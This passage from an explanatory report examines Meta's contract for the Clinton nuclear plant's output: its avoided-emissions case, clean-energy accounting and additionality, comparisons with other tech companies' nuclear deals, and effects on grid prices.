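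This figure could be too low because Murphy and Chang assumed federal tax credits for wind and solar that Congress has since cut back. Their later study of Quad Cities reflects the new rules and more recent demand forecasts, and its results imply about 0.31 tons per MWh. The plants are in different locations and the studies cover different years, so the higher figure does not apply directly to Clinton.

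A larger problem with crediting these benefits to Meta is that the study compares an open plant with a closed one but does not estimate how likely closure was. If there was a 10 percent chance that Clinton would have closed in 2027 without Meta, the contract's expected benefit is 10 percent of the total, or 3.4 million tons of avoided emissions and about $77 million a year in GDP. With a 50 percent chance, it is 17 million tons and about $380 million a year. The same calculation applies to the jobs and local taxes.

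If Clinton would otherwise have closed when the federal credit ended in 2032, Meta could claim the savings only for the remaining 14 years. At the average rate, this would be about 24 million tons, but the true figure would be lower because the study's estimated savings are larger in the earlier years, when gas is the main replacement.

### Can Meta count the power as clean?

Meta can claim Clinton's generation as clean under current accounting rules whether or not it saved the plant. The clean-energy attributes it buys can come from a plant of any age, and because Meta matches its electricity use annually, they only have to equal its consumption over the year. A company using annual matching could even use solar attributes to cover electricity it consumed at night.

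Hourly matching is stricter because the clean generation has to occur in the same hour as consumption. Clinton runs day and night, so it can cover a data center's steady demand in nearly every hour, except when it shuts down for refueling or repairs.

Additionality is the separate question of whether the purchase causes clean generation that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose Meta's new data centers use 9 million MWh a year, and Clinton produces the same amount, as it would have done anyway. Meta's accounts would show fully clean electricity under annual matching and almost fully clean under hourly matching. But other power plants would have to run more to meet the new demand. If they were gas plants emitting 0.4 tons per MWh, emissions would rise by 3.6 million tons a year.

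There is still a good argument for counting existing reactors. Losing a MWh of nuclear generation does as much damage as failing to add a MWh of wind or solar, and a rule that recognized only new plants would give companies no reason to prevent closures. Old reactors also need continuing investment, as Clinton's relicensing shows. Attributes were designed to establish who may claim a unit of clean generation, not to prove that the buyer caused it.

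The argument against the deal is that buying the claim to a plant's clean power can leave the grid unchanged. When the claim to Clinton's output passes from Illinois customers to Meta, the plant will generate about as much as before, but on paper Meta's electricity will look cleaner and Illinois customers' electricity will look dirtier. If Clinton would have stayed open anyway, the money could have paid for a new clean plant instead.

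Meta can therefore reasonably say that it has bought clean electricity attributes equal to its consumption. The claim that its purchase reduces emissions is much harder to support. That claim is strongest for the planned uprate, which would supply less than 3 percent of the plant's output. For the rest of the output, it depends entirely on how strong the case is that Clinton would have closed without the agreement.

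The accounting rules are under revision. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose 2015 guidance on purchased electricity permits annual matching and does not require additionality. In October 2025 the organization proposed requiring hourly matching with clean generation from a grid region that could plausibly deliver power to the buyer. Consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and the final standard was scheduled for late 2027, after Meta's contract begins.

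Under those proposals, Clinton's location would matter more than its age. Its output could count toward Meta's data centers in nearby parts of MISO, such as the one in Altoona, Iowa, but might not count toward the one in DeKalb, Illinois, which is in PJM. The proposals would not add an additionality test to companies' main emissions accounts. The organization is separately considering how companies might report the emissions their purchases avoid, an approach Meta has supported through a business group, the Emissions First Partnership. Under that approach, Clinton's existing output would earn Meta little credit unless the plant would otherwise have closed.

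## How does Clinton compare with other technology company contracts for nuclear power?

The Clinton agreement was Meta's first announced nuclear contract, and it adds little new capacity compared with most of the big deals of 2026. About 3 percent of its 1,121 MW will be new, versus about 17 percent in Meta's later contracts with Vistra, another owner of merchant plants, and a quarter or more in the deals Amazon and Google made with Constellation in autumn 2026. The Clinton contract is simpler than most, though, because it doesn't change where the plant's electricity goes.

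### Meta's other nuclear deals

In December 2024, Meta asked developers to propose 1 to 4 gigawatts (GW) of new nuclear capacity in the United States. Six months later, it announced a contract for Clinton, a reactor of slightly more than 1 GW (1,000 MW) that had been running since 1987. Deals for new reactors followed in January 2026, when Meta announced agreements with Vistra and two reactor developers, TerraPower and Oklo. These agreements cover up to 6.6 GW by 2035, not counting Clinton, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

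Only the Vistra contracts, for 2,609 MW, are firm purchases from working plants. They last 20 years, and deliveries were due to begin in late 2026. Meta is buying 2,176 MW of energy and capacity from Perry and Davis-Besse, two single-reactor plants in Ohio. The other 433 MW will be added in stages until 2034, through uprates at those plants and at Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania.

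Most of that new capacity is still years away. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, indicated in February 2026 that the company would probably turn to uprates after 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026). The US Department of Energy has since offered Vistra a loan of up to $4.2 billion for uprates and modernization at the three plants, but Vistra must meet several conditions first.

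The Ohio plants have a history much like Clinton's. A previous owner planned to retire both early, according to Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026). The NRC has renewed each plant's license once, as it has Clinton's. Perry's license lasts until 2046, almost as long as Clinton's, but Davis-Besse's expires in 2037, roughly halfway through a 20-year contract. Vistra plans to seek a second renewal for all three of its plants, which would add 20 years to each license.

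The remaining 3,990 MW would come from reactors that nobody has built. That is almost exactly the top of the range Meta asked for in 2024, but its commitments here are looser:

- **TerraPower:** Meta is funding early development of two of the company's sodium-cooled Natrium reactors, which could supply up to 690 MW from 2032. It also holds rights to energy from up to six more, totaling 2,100 MW, by 2035.
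- **Oklo:** Meta will pay in advance for power from a planned 1,200 MW site in Pike County, Ohio. The first reactors could start as early as 2030.

TerraPower had not chosen sites for any of the eight reactors when Meta announced the deal, according to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Oklo had a site in Ohio but had changed the size of its reactor several times. The NRC denied Oklo's application for a 1.5 MW version in 2022, and its first plant, in Idaho, is now supposed to produce 75 MW. At that size, the Ohio site would need 16 reactors.

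In November 2026, Oklo completed agreements to buy fuel for up to five reactors from the enrichment company Centrus, with deliveries starting in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026). Oklo will pay Centrus in advance, with support from Meta's prepayment. The deal matters because these reactors use uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel, and as recently as 2020 no commercial plant in the United States could make it. Five 75 MW reactors would supply 375 MW, less than a third of the planned total.

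Including Clinton, Meta's nuclear deals total about 7.7 GW. Roughly 42 percent is existing capacity, 6 percent is uprates and 52 percent is unbuilt reactors. Meta has therefore supported far more new nuclear capacity than the Clinton deal alone suggests, but it has firm contracts for very little of it.

### Restarts, neighbors and grid purchases

Microsoft's contract with Constellation depends on restarting a closed reactor. It covers all 835 MW of the Three Mile Island unit, which Constellation has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. The restart will add all of that capacity to today's grid, but it requires extensive work with nuclear and utility regulators. Nuclear News reported that Constellation cleared two more regulatory hurdles in the second quarter of 2026 and that Dominguez expected the reactor to restart in the second half of 2027. Google's agreement with NextEra Energy supports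 a similar restart of more than 600 MW at Duane Arnold in Iowa.

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, first planned to put up to 960 MW of data centers next to Susquehanna, a working nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where Talen Energy owns 2,228 MW of capacity. The plant would have supplied the data centers directly instead of through the transmission network, leaving as little as 1,268 MW of Talen's share for the grid.

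This required a change to the plant's grid connection agreement, which regulators had to approve. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) voted 2–1 to reject an amendment that would have raised the on-site load from 300 to 480 MW. It found that PJM, the grid operator, had not justified the special terms. Two utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, had argued that the data centers would still benefit from the grid without paying their share. They estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers.

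Amazon and Talen replaced their earlier plan in June 2025, about a week after Meta announced the Clinton contract. Under the new agreement, Amazon buys up to 1,920 MW through the grid for at least 16 years, and can use it at data centers elsewhere in PJM. The local utility has to upgrade its transmission network, but Talen told Utility Dive that the deal did not need FERC's approval.

Clinton's contract requires even fewer changes. The reactor keeps its existing connection to MISO, and Constellation can keep selling its electricity there at market prices under its existing federal authorization. Meta's data centers still get their power from their usual suppliers. The contract transfers the clean energy attributes and probably some of the price risk, neither of which alters a grid connection or a regulated rate. The NRC's approval for part of the uprate is a separate decision about safety.

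State regulators can have a role when a deal affects a regulated utility's customers, as with Oracle's planned subscription at Point Beach in Wisconsin. Oracle expects to pay about $300 million in rising energy costs that the utility's customers would otherwise face, according to World Nuclear News.

### How much of the capacity is new?

Amazon has two more large contracts with existing plants. It agreed to buy up to 1,200 MW from Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas for 20 years. In autumn 2026 it signed a 20-year contract with Constellation for 690 MW from Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Constellation plans to add 190 MW of capacity there between 2030 and 2032. The 690 MW appears to include this new capacity, in which case the other 500 MW is existing output.

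Google made two agreements with Constellation a few days later. One is a 20-year contract supporting 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The other is a 15-year contract to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing PJM fleet.

| Buyer and plants | Existing MW | Added MW | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Clinton | 1,092 | 30 | 3% |
| Meta: Vistra's Ohio and Pennsylvania plants | 2,176 | 433 | 17% |
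| Amazon: Susquehanna | up to 1,920 | none announced | 0% |
| Amazon: Comanche Peak | up to 1,200 | none announced | 0% |
| Amazon: Calvert Cliffs | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| Google: Constellation's PJM plants | 2,700 | 890 | 25% |

These percentages depend partly on how much existing output a buyer includes. Google's uprate contract is entirely for new capacity, and its share falls to 25 percent only because the table adds the separate purchase. Meta is buying Beaver Valley's uprates but none of its existing output, which raises the Vistra figure. As a share of the plants' full capacity, the uprates add about 11 percent at both Calvert Cliffs and the three Vistra plants, and still just under 3 percent at Clinton.

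Clinton has less room to grow because the NRC already approved a large uprate in 2002, which let the plant raise its reactor's heat output by 20 percent. The case for Meta's contract therefore depends much more on keeping the existing capacity open, though a small uprate does not mean that Meta negotiated badly.

The companies' announcements emphasize the new capacity more than the existing supply. Constellation (2026) put the 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in its headline. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Google's head of energy, Corio (2026), described the 890 MW of uprates but did not mention the 2,700 MW of existing supply.

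### The case for contracts with existing plants

Supporters argue that these contracts fund clean capacity that can come online sooner than new reactors. An uprate uses an existing site, grid connection and workforce. Constellation expects to complete the first of Google's uprates by 2028 and all of them before the end of 2032.

The announced dates for new reactors are not much later than those for uprates, and Oklo's 2030 target is earlier than many of the uprate dates. But neither Oklo nor TerraPower has finished a commercial reactor, so they are more likely to miss their dates. Uprates also look cheaper. Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion to add Google's 890 MW, or about $4.8 million per MW. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly three times as much per MW.

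Long contracts can also help owners decide whether to renew licenses. The licenses at Calvert Cliffs expire in 2034 and 2036, and Constellation said Amazon's commitment would help give it the "revenue certainty" to seek another 20 years. Constellation made the same argument about Clinton, though in both cases another buyer might have come forward.

Dominguez has defended the use of existing plants more bluntly. He told investors in August 2026 that if every data center had to wait for new power plants, "we might as well hand over the keys to China". He said existing generation would be the "bedrock" of the early data economy because it was available quickly.

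### What happens to everyone else's prices?

Although the contract and the data centers have different effects, critics worry that wealthy technology companies are reserving existing clean power while their data centers push up prices for other customers.

Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of power plants, including Clinton, and its highest demand is 9,500 MW. If Meta signs a virtual PPA for Clinton and builds nothing, supply and demand stay the same, so there is no direct reason for prices to change. If Meta then opens a 1,000 MW data center, demand rises to 10,500 MW and the region is 500 MW short, which pushes prices up whether or not Meta has a contract with Clinton. The 30 MW uprate reduces the shortage to 470 MW. But if Clinton would have closed without the contract, the shortage would have been nearly 1,600 MW, and the contract would have helped other customers a great deal.

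The same reasoning applies to Susquehanna. A 960 MW data center uses the same amount of power whether it is beside the plant or 100 miles away on the same grid. Moving the purchase onto the grid helps settle who pays for transmission but does not increase the supply of electricity.

There is good evidence that data center demand itself raises electricity costs. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of PJM's capacity auction for 2025–26, which totaled $14.7 billion. It has argued that large new data centers should bring their own new generation. A contract for a plant's existing output would not meet that standard, and an uprate would meet it only for the megawatts it adds.

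A contract can still affect other customers indirectly. If it persuades a company to build a data center sooner, or in a region already short of power, it is partly responsible for the new demand. Dominguez's argument about speed implies this can happen. It is less likely at Clinton because the published terms do not tie the contract to a particular data center and Meta does not need the plant's power to connect one.

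If Meta did agree to a fixed price, the contract would also protect it when new data centers, including its own, pushed up the market price. Households whose suppliers had no similar contract would eventually pay more, although the contract itself would not have caused the increase.

Google says that other grid customers will bear none of the costs of its uprates. That is reasonable for the equipment, but it leaves out the effect of Google's new demand on market prices. If Google added 3,590 MW of data centers in PJM to match its two agreements, the uprates would supply about a quarter of their needs. Plants already serving the grid would have to supply the rest until someone built more. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) promises lower costs from Vistra's projects. The extra supply should make prices lower than they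 would otherwise be, but prices could still rise if demand grows faster than supply.

Politicians have had reason to welcome any added power supply. Seddiq (2026) reported in *Meta to Invest in Nuclear Plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania for AI* that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, called the grid operator PJM "broken" and "too damn slow" in December 2025. A month later, Shapiro praised the Vistra deal because it would add power to the grid.

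Uprates cannot meet this demand for long because each reactor's output can be raised only so far. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the country also needs to restart and build reactors. The federal goal for uprates and restarts combined is 5 GW by 2030, less than Meta alone hopes to secure through its nuclear deals.

In the meantime, technology companies are also turning to gas. *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas* (Nutall, 2026) reports that Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, is due to get a gas plant more than twice the size of a large solar project whose output Meta agreed to buy in September 2026. Buying Clinton's attributes can balance some of that gas use in Meta's annual clean energy accounts, but it does not reduce the gas plant's emissions.
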